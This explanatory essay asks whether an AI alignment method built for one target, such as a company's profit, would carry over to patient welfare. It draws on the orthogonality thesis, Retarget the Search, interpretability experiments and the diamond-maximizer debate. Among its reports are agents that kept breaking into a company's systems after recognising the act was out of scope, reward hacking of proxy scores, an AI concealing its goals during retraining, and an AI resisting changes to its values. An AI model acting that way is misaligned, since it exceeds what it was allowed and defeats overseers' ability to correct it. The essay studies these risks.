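# Whether a Method That Aligns an AI to One Set of Values Would Work for a Better One

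## What it means for an alignment method to transfer

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act in accordance with a chosen set of values, goals or instructions, called the target. An alignment method is a procedure meant to do this, such as a way of training the system. A method transfers if it worked for one target and also works for another, with similar effort and reliability. Transfer matters because the people who first learn to direct a powerful AI may not direct it at anything that benefits the rest of the world, and others may later want to use what they learned.

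Suppose that a company has made a powerful AI that reliably serves the company's profit. The AI sets prices, bargains with suppliers and plans investments, and it keeps pursuing profit in markets where its engineers never tested it. It does not invent sales to make its results look better. A hospital network then hires the same engineers to build an AI that serves patients' welfare. The engineers bring their training software, their experience of how an AI can cheat on a score, and their tests for catching it. They also bring years of data on sales and costs, which will be of little use on a ward. They are used to a target that an accountant can total every quarter, but no hospital keeps accounts of its patients' welfare. Some of their knowledge will carry over, but people disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in the parts of the new job where it won't.

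Even the company's half of this story is still an assumption. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on, partly because other agents were doing the same.

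### Aiming and choosing the target

To meet the hospital's request, somebody has to decide what serving patients consists of, and somebody has to get the AI to do it. Roko (2023) named these two jobs in *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, an essay for the online forum LessWrong. "Aimability" is the creation of AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" is the creation of goals for AI systems that "we ultimately think lead to the best outcomes". In plainer terms, the jobs are aiming and choosing the target. The company's engineers are experts in aiming, and their old employer never needed much help with choosing the target.

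Roko also goes beyond the definitions by claiming that people can work on aiming without knowing much about goals, because the mechanisms of aiming "don't care much" about which goal they serve. He compares this to car design, where building a good engine is mostly independent of deciding where to drive. This is true of cars because the same roads lead to most destinations. Whether targets for an AI are alike in that way is an empirical question. Defining aiming and goals separately cannot settle it, because two jobs can be distinct and still depend on each other, as an architect's and a builder's do.

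The word "alignment" can refer to aiming an AI at goals or to choosing those goals, which makes claims about progress hard to interpret. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls split about evenly between the two meanings. He worries that the shared word draws researchers towards aiming, where they can publish improvements on a metric, and leaves the choice of goals to whoever wants it. Cotra's essay *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* makes the same distinction. She uses "perfectly aligned" to describe an AI that does not want to deliberately disregard its designers' intent, which is not enough to make it good for the world.

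Two meanings may be too few. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three in the machine-learning literature:

- *Task reliability*: the AI does what its developers or users want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness*: the AI, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- *Takeover avoidance*: a highly capable future AI does not pursue effects in the world that humans would not want, beyond their power to stop it.

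We assume that the company's AI meets the standard of task reliability, but it could still fail on social judiciousness. A recommender system, for example, can raise click-through rates as its designers wanted while critics call it misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness. Jha and colleagues add that work towards one of these ideals can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements improves reliability and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it also makes the system more competent without adding a safeguard. So an engineer who tells the hospital that the company has "solved alignment" tells it very little unless she says which ideal she means. The word "values" is similarly vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that authors often leave it undefined and rely on background knowledge that they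 take for granted.

### How a language model gets its conduct

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Developers shape a model's behavior in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue many kinds of text, such as a discharge letter or a sales pitch, but it isn't specialized for any particular task. The next stage is fine-tuning on example answers. People or other models write the kind of replies the developer wants, and further training makes the model's replies resemble them.

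The next stage is training on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that get a high score, called the reward, from the second model. A related technique, direct preference optimization, learns from the comparisons without a separate scoring model. Rewards can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or, in the company's case, how much money a plan makes in a simulated market.

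Some developers also use a constitution, a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against these principles, providing feedback that human raters would otherwise have to give.

At each stage after pretraining, the developer specifies the target through example answers, raters' choices, a scoring rule or the wording of a constitution. The algorithms that adjust the network stay the same, which is the main reason to think engineers could simply swap one target for another. But what the developer supplies is always a proxy, a measurable stand-in that may leave out part of the target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as a partial encoding of human values gathered from people's rankings of answers.

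A proxy can fail in simple ways. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled collecting points and never finished the race. Großmann cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved performance by the true standard and then made it worse.

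### Four senses of transfer

People who disagree about whether a method would transfer often have different tests in mind. There are at least four, and each adds a demand to the ones before it:

1. *The procedure runs.* The engineers can replace the old specification with a new one and carry out the same steps.
2. *The cost is similar.* The new target needs about as much data, expertise and labour as the old one.
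3. *The reliability is similar.* The new AI keeps to its target as well as the old one did, including out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those in its training.
4. *The failures are no more harmful.* When the new AI does go wrong, the people affected suffer no more than they did from the old one's mistakes.

It is easy to show that the procedure runs with different values, but that doesn't show what kind of AI the hospital will end up with. If the company's constitution told the AI to prefer the plan with the higher expected margin, the engineers can write instead that it should prefer the plan that is better for the patient, and the training software will accept either sentence. Methods that developers promote as making AI safe also run with targets that few would call good. Großmann cites an argument by Ball and Hackemann (2026) that alignment methods can also serve censorship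 and manipulation.

The new target may well take more effort than the old one. The company's records already held a figure for every decision's result. For welfare, clinicians would have to judge cases one at a time, they would sometimes disagree, and some results would take years to appear. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, suspects a deeper mismatch, in which values that are "highly unnatural or esoteric" under one training method or format of specification are easy to reach under another. If so, the engineers' method could be applicable to the new target but need an unreasonable amount of data, when another method would have needed far less. Grietzer considers this no less plausible than the discovery of a fully generic method, but does not report a case.

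Reliability out of distribution is harder to judge, because the training data cannot show it directly. Suppose that, in the hospital's records, the patients who went home sooner were usually the ones who recovered well. An AI trained on those records might learn to favour early discharge. It would appear to work very well in an ordinary year but do great harm in an epidemic, when patients sent home early no longer tend to recover well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the example, the company's AI faced the same kind of risk but did not make this error. The engineers may have a technique that prevents it, which they could bring with them, or the error may have been less likely with profit as the goal.

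The engineers couldn't bring the hospital a guarantee of reliability either. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify that a system has an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. The company's confidence must therefore rest on a record of tests, and the hospital would have to start its own record. The limit Agarwal proved applies to every target, so it gives no reason to think welfare is a harder target than profit.

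A method could meet the first three demands and fail the last. If the company's AI and the hospital's AI each make one bad decision in ten thousand, the company's may lose a sale while the hospital's may give a patient a fatal dose. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies the general problem mathematically. It finds that whether an agent with catastrophic values slips through an imperfect alignment technique depends on the true values as well as on the technique's accuracy. A technique accurate enough for one set of values may therefore not be accurate enough for another.

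### A new AI or a changed one

The hospital could ask the engineers to build a new AI using what they already know, or it could buy the company's AI and ask the engineers to change its values. People who say that developers could "load" other values later, a view Gabriel calls the simple thesis, do not always say which of these they mean.

Only the engineers' knowledge has to carry over if they build a new AI, because they can start from a pretrained model that nobody has yet trained to pursue profit. To change the existing AI, they have to remove the old target as well as instil a new one, and habits from the old training may survive in situations that the retraining does not cover.

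Very capable systems might also hide their objectives during retraining. Jha and colleagues reason that an AI whose long-term objectives conflict with those of the humans around it has an incentive to hide them until nobody can interfere. An AI that really did pursue profit, and could tell it was being retrained, would have reason to behave like a devoted nurse until the retraining ended. This is an argument about what such a system would do, and it applies only if training has produced stable objectives of that kind. It doesn't directly apply to a new AI that was never trained to pursue profit. If the engineers failed to convert the company's AI, they would have learned that it resists change, and the hospital might still get what it wanted by training a new one.

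The company might also have built its AI to follow whatever instructions its operator gives, and then instructed it to pursue profit. In that case, the hospital could give it a different goal without retraining it.

### What "benign" means

A target is benign if it is good for the people and other beings it affects, not only for the AI's owner. This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is good for someone and about who should judge.

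Gabriel describes a minimalist aim, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. He contrasts it with a maximalist aim, which is to tie AI to the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. The hospital needs something closer to the minimalist aim, since a target can be better than profit without being the best. Profit and a better target also don't always conflict, because a company can make money by treating patients well.

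Even so, the hospital will meet hard cases from its first day, and giving patients what they prefer won't resolve all of them. In a summary of his paper for DeepMind, the AI company where he works, Gabriel says that preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people who have lived with poverty or discrimination lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. If a patient is used to poor care and asks for little, an AI that satisfied her wishes would give her poor care. If the AI served her interests instead, somebody would have to say what those are, perhaps contradicting her. Both approaches also leave open which patient should get the last bed in intensive care.

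*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that such difficulties are built into any fixed statement of values. Facts about what people do or say cannot establish what ought to happen. Human values are plural, and often there is no common measure for trading one against another. A fixed statement will also come to fit badly as the AI's own activity changes its circumstances. The essay criticizes specification that is "closed" to revision, so a hospital that reviewed its constitution every year would escape part of the criticism.

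Gabriel responds to disagreement by looking for principles that people with very different moral views could accept as fair, without first settling which view is true. He suggests looking in three places: beliefs that most moral traditions already share, such as support for human rights; the principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and voting and public deliberation. Großmann grants that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because hospitals already have ethics committees and consent rules that many people accept while disagreeing about particular decisions.

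The dispute also affects any attempt to measure transfer. Großmann points out that if people work out what they intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as misalignment. He recommends judging an AI against a target fixed in advance. The company can do this easily because accounting rules give shareholders a common profit figure, even though they may disagree over next quarter's profit and next decade's. The hospital would have to agree on its own standard before training began. Without one, two doctors could review the same ten thousand decisions and count different numbers of failures, and the engineers could not tell whether their method had worked as well for patients as for profit.

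## The argument that any values can be loaded later

The hospital network that hired the company's engineers is relying on what Gabriel calls the simple thesis, the claim that the technical problem of alignment can be solved in a way that lets people "load" whatever principles or values they like later. Some who hold this thesis also assume that the philosophical questions can wait. Gabriel doubts the thesis because the way developers build an agent may influence which values they can give it.

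The simple thesis, as defined, requires only that some solution to the technical problem would leave the choice of values open. It would still be true if the company had found a different solution that works for profit and little else. The hospital needs the stronger claim that the solution the company found leaves that choice open.

### Three premises

The argument that the company's method will transfer has three premises:

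1. *Separability*: an AI's competence and its goals are separate, so almost any goal can go with any level of competence.
2. *Input*: the method takes the target as an input. The developer supplies a target, and the method produces an AI that pursues it.
3. *Indifference*: nothing in the method's success depends on which target the developer supplies.

If all three are true, the hospital can use the company's method with patients' welfare as the goal instead of profit, and get an AI that is just as capable and reliable.

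The argument depends mostly on indifference. Separability and input imply that the engineers can run the procedure again and might get a useful AI, but not that the second attempt will cost the same or work as well. Machine-translation software, for example, takes a pair of languages as its input, but it works much better between English and French than between two languages with few published texts. Even indifference doesn't account for the harm that a failure would cause.

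People may grant indifference too easily because they picture an agent as a machine in which the goal is one small, replaceable part.

### An agent with a replaceable goal

Decision theorists write this picture as a formula:

π* = argmax_π Σ_o P(o | π) · U(o)

Here π is a policy, or way of acting, and o is a possible outcome. P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows the policy, and U(o) is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's standard. For each policy, the agent multiplies the U of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the policy's expected U, and "argmax" means the agent picks the policy with the highest expected U. P is the agent's world model, the comparison of policies is its search, and U is its target. An engineer can replace U without changing the world model or the search.

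Suppose the hospital has an operating theatre free on Friday afternoon, and its AI considers three uses for it. A cosmetic operation would earn $9,000 and give the patient 0.1 extra years of healthy life. A hip replacement has a 90% chance of going well, which would earn $4,000 and add 2 healthy years, and a 10% chance of a complication that costs $6,000 and adds none. The AI could also keep the theatre free for emergencies. There is a 30% chance that an emergency patient arrives, in which case operating would earn $1,000 and add 10 healthy years. There is a 70% chance that nobody comes, in which case the idle staff would cost $2,000.

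| Policy | Expected profit | Expected healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic operation | $9,000 | 0.1 |
| Hip replacement | 0.9 × $4,000 − 0.1 × $6,000 = $3,000 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Keep the theatre free | 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $2,000 = −$1,100 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

The AI books the cosmetic operation if U is profit, but keeps the operating theatre free if U is healthy years. It compares the same three policies using the same beliefs about complications and emergencies, but the change in U reverses their ranking.

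The example works because the world model predicted healthy years as well as dollars. If it had predicted only income and costs, the engineer could not have written a U that favoured health, because U can only score what the predicted outcomes include. An AI that learned its world model from the company's sales records may have this limitation.

Some real systems are built much like the formula. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes a planner with a frozen world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and no longer changes. The planner draws candidate actions at random, predicts where they lead, and uses the predictions that best match a target to guide its next draw. In one comparison, the researchers changed the target but kept the starting point, random seeds and search settings fixed. The work shows that a planner can run with any of several targets and still perform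 better with some than with others. However, the targets were different ways of guiding the planner to the same final goal, so the comparison did not test different values.

### Agents that could exist

The best-known support for separability is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

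Bostrom argues that the thesis would not be refuted even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it needs to understand those facts, so a highly intelligent agent might not discover what is morally right and then want to do it. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

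The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered people enormous wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so the goal is tractable. According to the weak form, this means that at least one possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and can be at least as good at making paperclips as someone who does it for the aliens' money. The strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because of a mental defect that hid how pointless they were and also made it worse at planning.

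This is encouraging for the hospital. If skilled doctors can work out how to improve patients' welfare when someone pays them to, then an AI that wants patients to do well for its own sake could exist, and it could be at least as good at the job. But the hospital also has to build that AI, and Bostrom warns in a footnote that orthogonality does not imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for someone who knew how to create the intelligence. He also thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values, which conflicts with indifference even though he accepts orthogonality.

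An edit to the encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction clearer. The revision history of *Orthogonality Thesis*, the version of the entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, shows a change to the sentence that defines the strong form. In the old wording, there is no extra difficulty "in creating" an agent to pursue a goal, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. In the new wording, there is no extra difficulty in "the existence of" such an agent. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky probably made the change in November 2023, since one of his logged edits from that month has exactly the right number of added and deleted characters. The old wording could have misled readers into thinking the thesis supports indifference.

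Arbital's entry also says that not every design suits every goal. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that searches through possible programs within limits on their length and running time. AIXI-tl can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it the goal of creating massive diamonds in the outside world. A hospital could aim such a design at good entries in patients' records but would struggle to aim it at the patients' recovery. This does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that at least one suitable agent is possible for each goal.

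Closer to what the hospital needs is a separate claim that the entry calls "value loadability", which is that humans could feasibly use at least one development method that lets them freely choose the AI's utility function, the U in the formula. Orthogonality does not establish this claim. Researchers have written exact mathematical descriptions of agents in which U is a free choice, including agents that can reason about themselves. As of early 2017, however, the computing time of those self-reasoning agents grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered, which made them far too slow for any practical use. Even if some method does allow a free choice of U, the company may have used a different one.

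Some researchers doubt separability itself. In comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to 99% confidence in orthogonality. If it fails, human values seem to him "a much more likely failure case" than paperclips. According to Arbital, one of his reasons is that a powerful AI may have to retrain parts of itself, and may be able to supervise this properly only if its goal is a direct function of its sense data. He does not consider this the most likely outcome. If it did happen, an AI might be able to stably pursue a figure in a company's accounts but not the welfare of patients.

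One argument for orthogonality is also a reason to doubt that values can be loaded later. Arbital's entry describes offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that people would die if he took it. An intelligent paperclip-maker would likewise refuse to become benevolent, since it would then make fewer paperclips. This shows how an agent could keep a strange goal without reasoning badly. By the same logic, a capable AI that truly wanted profit would resist retraining.

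### Retarget the Search

Even if the right agent could exist, an engineer would still need a way to give it the chosen goal. In the formula, the goal is a separate term, U, that anyone can overwrite. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, calls a part like this a "goal slot". A neural network has many internal numbers, called weights, which training adjusts, but no part labelled as its goal.

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, makes the most concrete proposal for turning the target into a direct input. He calls it "Retarget the Search". It would use interpretability tools, which let researchers examine what happens inside a trained network, and it has three steps:

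1. Identify the AI's internal concept of the chosen target, such as what its user intends.
2. Identify the general-purpose search process with which the AI solves problems.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

For the company's AI, the engineers would disconnect the search from the concept of profit and connect it to the concept of patients' welfare. The AI would keep its knowledge and its skill at planning.

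This plan depends on two assumptions about what training has produced. The first is that the AI already has a concept that corresponds to the target. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because they study the same world. For example, collisions between the molecules in a box of gas soon wipe out almost all information about their earlier motion, so any observer, human or not, who wants to predict the gas will end up using its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. The second assumption is that the AI has a search process that engineers can point at different goals. If training had produced only a large collection of habits that happened to make money, there would be no search to redirect.

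If both assumptions hold, the proposal would solve the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. People would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth guesses that some targets will be easier than others to express in an AI's internal concepts, with "user intention" more likely to work than "human values". So the most direct way of making the target an input is not guaranteed to work equally well for every target. He also does not consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

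In the comments on Wentworth's essay, critics question whether the search can stay the same when the goal changes. One points out that a model cannot score 10^100 plans, so much of its work is deciding which few to consider. In the operating theatre example, the AI had only three policies to compare. An AI that schedules a whole hospital has far too many to check, and after long training on profit it might generate only profitable ones. If an engineer then changed U to healthy years, the AI might still never keep the theatre free, because it would not consider that plan.

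Another critic gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which speeds up its search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone asked it to collect as many pawns as possible, those rules would not help, and finding equally good ones would probably take a whole new round of learning. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, measuring the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, helps to find a route through a maze whatever the start and finish. He adds that people can take on jobs as different as housing 13 guests at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He accepts that specialised AIs may be like Stockfish but does not expect this of the general AIs that would pose most of the danger.

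Later in the discussion, a commenter suggests that a retargeted AI would pursue human values inefficiently "but well enough to save the day". The critic who mentioned Stockfish thinks the loss of efficiency could be very large and would matter even under moderate competition. In the hospital's case, the AI really would serve patients, but it would be much worse at this than the company's AI was at making money.

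### Looking for goals inside trained networks

Researchers have since tested parts of this proposal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents with no built-in planner that learned by trial and error to push boxes in a puzzle game. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to decode where an agent planned to move the boxes. They could also steer what the agent did by altering that activity. This is good evidence that training can produce something like search, but it doesn't show that engineers can point the search at a new goal, because the game has no other goals for the agent to pursue.

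*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports a more direct attempt. The researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft that rewards many achievements. Probes of the agent's activity could predict its next achievement, but probes that received only the agent's view of the game did about as well. Changing the activity along the directions the probes had found did not give the agent a new goal.

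Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough to make the original match the retrained copy. However, each set of weights served one goal that was already useful in the original game, and the researcher saw no way to use them for an arbitrary goal. The agent seemed to have reflexes tied to specific goals and no long-range reasoning that could serve others. The technique also required a retrained copy for every goal, so a developer would still have had to train for each new one.

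A small agent that knows only one game may be a poor guide to larger systems. The researcher notes that agents based on language models may have learned about almost any goal from their training text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. They decoded a rough map, the approximate location of the goal and several steps of a plan from the model's internal activity. But when the grid contained a key that had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Specifying the goal in the prompt therefore did not fully determine what the model pursued.

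The closest thing to overwriting U in a working system comes from robotics. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) used a model that controls a simulated robot according to written instructions. They replaced the model's internal features for one word, such as "stove", with those for "wooden cabinet", without changing the written instruction. In the best cases, the robot carried out the other task in 20 out of 20 runs. Random replacements in the same scene never had this effect. Success varied between scenes, and edits to the goal word worked only in the early layers of the network.

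The robot already did both tasks when instructed, so the edit had much the same effect as a different instruction and did not give the model a goal it had never learned to pursue. The instruction also did not always matter. In one set of tasks, the model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction, and the researchers had to select scenes in which it depended on the words. In the remaining scenes, the target had little influence on the robot's behavior, because training had already taught it what to do there.

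*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that networks do not directly encode goals at all. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. They explain that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that most goals become indistinguishable. The experiment is weak evidence against Retarget the Search, however, because the networks only sorted data points and did not need to plan. The classifier also used only the weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues found the map and plans in the activity of a model carrying out a task.

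In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still intends to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search, and he still regards natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. One commenter doubts that the concepts in human values are natural ones for an AI. The energy of a gas is a useful concept for any mind that studies the gas, but concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. If so, the engineers might find a precise concept of profit inside the company's AI but only a rough approximation of what the hospital means by welfare.

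## The argument that the method matters more than the target

Wentworth's plan to redirect an AI's search assumes that training has produced a search that engineers can redirect. Nate Soares doubts that the first powerful AIs will have a "goal slot" that would allow this. In a 2023 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that "the lion's share" of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all", and that working out what to point it at is the smaller part. If he is right, the company in our example has done something that nobody yet knows how to do, and the hospital needs mostly the same thing.

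### Why early AIs may lack a goal slot

Soares expects the first minds that people make to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", a pile of kludges (improvised fixes that work well enough together) with no separate part that sets the goal. Some readers took him to mean that every practical AI is neatly organised around one objective and that the difficulty is installing the right one, but he rejects this reading.

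The company's AI might have learned habits in training such as favouring high margins, avoiding anything that could lead to a lawsuit, and building up large cash reserves. In ordinary trading, these habits together make money. But they can also conflict, and an AI that can examine its own thinking may notice the conflicts and start to resolve them. Soares calls this process reflection, and he thinks its result depends on details that developers cannot predict. The AI might conclude that it wants profit, or that it wants cash and that trading is a distraction.

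Soares believes that a fully superintelligent AI will have settled on a particular goal, and he guesses that its internal design will be tidy too. But by then the AI won't let anyone change the goal, so developers would have to build something like a stable goal slot earlier. He thinks this takes a mastery of cognition that they are very unlikely to gain unless they deliberately favour designs they can understand and aim.

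The essay explains this position without arguing for it, so its readers did much of the arguing. One objected that people can already point powerful cognition at chess. Another answered that it is easy to build an AI that knows only chess, but very hard to build one that knows the world, can act in many situations and still cares only about chess. The company's AI sets prices, bargains and plans investments, so it is one of the hard cases.

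A third reader pointed out that "goal slot" could mean either a place where an AI holds its current task, such as moving its left foot forward, so that its parts can work together, or a place for a final goal that never changes. An AI might well have a slot for tasks and none for a final goal. The robot in Perales Valdes and Garg's experiments, which went to a different object when they edited one word's features, had at most a slot for tasks. Soares's claim is about final goals, so an AI that takes instructions well today is only weak evidence against it.

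### The diamond maximizer

MIRI's researchers isolate this problem with a thought experiment in which the challenge is to design an AI that definitely makes as much diamond as it can. They chose diamond because it is simple. People can tell whether a lump of carbon is a diamond without first settling what makes a good life, so if a design fails, the fault lies in the method of giving the AI its target rather than the choice of target. The challenge even allows unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power. The hope is that anyone who solved it would have learned how to direct an AI toward targets in general.

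People often respond to the challenge with a training plan that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some situations. Soares says this misses the point. An AI that makes a little diamond does not meet the challenge, and neither does one that probably makes a decent amount but spends most of its resources on other things, although he counts that as more progress. In both cases the AI's interest in diamonds is one kludge among many, and the designer doesn't know which kludges will survive when the AI reflects on its values.

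Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, offered the most detailed plan of this kind in 2022. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds, and he considered a pure maximizer an unnatural target. In his story it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone, because diamonds are the only measure of success.

The developers in Turner's story begin with a large pretrained network that already has a concept of diamond. They train it to imitate people moving around, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. They then reward the AI for approaching diamonds. Sometimes they put another object in the diamond's place and penalise the AI for approaching it, so that it doesn't just learn to like shiny things. Later they give it harder tasks, such as chess and difficult mazes, always with a diamond at the end.

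Turner expects this training to produce several "shards", each of which influences the AI's decisions in particular situations. The AI would have shards for power, games and human approval as well as for diamonds. The diamond shard would grow strongest, because diamonds were present whenever the AI earned a reward. Once the AI understood its own training, it would protect its interest in diamonds, since losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds.

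Soares replied that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think. If developers add tasks that require thought, the AI will also come to value things like understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. It may also acquire substitutes for the target, such as glittering objects or being close to diamonds. He expects the plan to collapse when the AI reflects on this mixture. He compares the AI to a person who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one but could still drop a nuclear bomb. On noticing the inconsistency, that person might decide to care more about distant strangers or conclude that the reluctance to kill at close range was irrational, and their present feelings do not settle which.

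Turner was not worried about the extra values, as long as the AI also valued diamonds. He asked why an AI with a strong diamond shard would ever adopt a revised goal that produced no diamonds. One reader suggested that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as the one for power, would drive the reflection and have the most influence on its outcome. The diamond shard might be more like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would count among their considered values. Turner's defence therefore works only if the diamond shard already governs the AI's planning when reflection begins. He agreed that the question needs much more serious thought, perhaps a mathematical theory of how shards form coalitions.

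### What success with one target would prove

If the company's AI met Soares's standard, it would go on pursuing profit however much it rethought itself. The engineers would then know how to keep a chosen goal stable through reflection, and Soares's account of why this is difficult doesn't depend on what the goal is. The hospital would still have to specify patients' welfare, but its engineers would bring with them the rarer skill of keeping a goal stable.

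This inference requires that the engineers gave the AI its goal, and a single success with profit would not prove that they did. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI trained to succeed at hard tasks may come to seek them whether or not anyone intends it to. A company that wants profit, or a ruler who wants power, might therefore get a satisfactory AI partly by luck. Diamonds are a better test, because an AI has little reason to stockpile them unless someone has made it want them.

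It would be better still to know that the same engineers could have hit a different target. A reader of the debate between Soares and Turner proposed training a million AIs with varied rewards, and trying to make them care about bananas and chairs as well as diamonds, to learn how developers can steer values. This would directly measure how well a method for instilling one value works for another. But the reader also noted that the AIs that seemed to care most about bananas might only be the best liars. Researchers would need reliable interpretability tools to tell the difference.

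Soares's view also implies that if the company has succeeded only partly, with an AI that favours profit in most of the situations its engineers tried, then it has shown very little about how to aim a powerful AI at anything. One reader thought this too strong. He said that if an AI's kludges mostly pointed towards some goal, he would be unsure whether it would still pursue that goal after reflection. Soares answered that, according to his best models, naive training is quite likely to fail. But he allowed that a claim like this might deserve about 90% confidence rather than 99.9%, which leaves perhaps a one-in-ten chance that partial success would be enough.

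The discouraging implication also depends on the AI eventually reworking its own goals. An AI that only schedules operating theatres may never do that. In that case, the engineers' good record of training AI to pursue profit would be useful evidence about how well their methods work, and the hospital could reasonably pay for their experience.

### Whether human values are a harder target

Even if most of the problem is pointing an AI at any target at all, people disagree about how much of it is specifying a good one. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) gives what he calls a caricature of the view at MIRI, in which 99% of the problem is aiming the AI and 1% is choosing the right values. In the discussion that followed, Soares described picking something worth optimising for as less than 20% of the problem. The whole problem is so hard that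 even a tenth of it could be a large research programme.

Barnett argues that language models have made the remainder smaller than MIRI expected. He distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can use to find the value of any outcome, and an AI that cares about maximising that function. An AI could understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, so its understanding alone would not give them the function.

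According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers used to treat specifying the value function as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his instructions left out most of what he cared about. But OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate value function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

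If Barnett is right, the hospital would be in a much better position. In the formula for an agent with a replaceable goal, U for profit comes from the company's accounts, but U for welfare had no comparable source. The engineers could get it by asking a language model to judge each predicted outcome, and welfare would then be about as easy to specify as profit.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, is getting something into the AI's preferences, and the complexity of human values makes this harder. Barnett answered that he had not claimed Yudkowsky thought the prediction would be hard. A commenter described the remaining disagreement as being about Barnett's view that a very short piece of code can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to query GPT about what is good.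 Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate.

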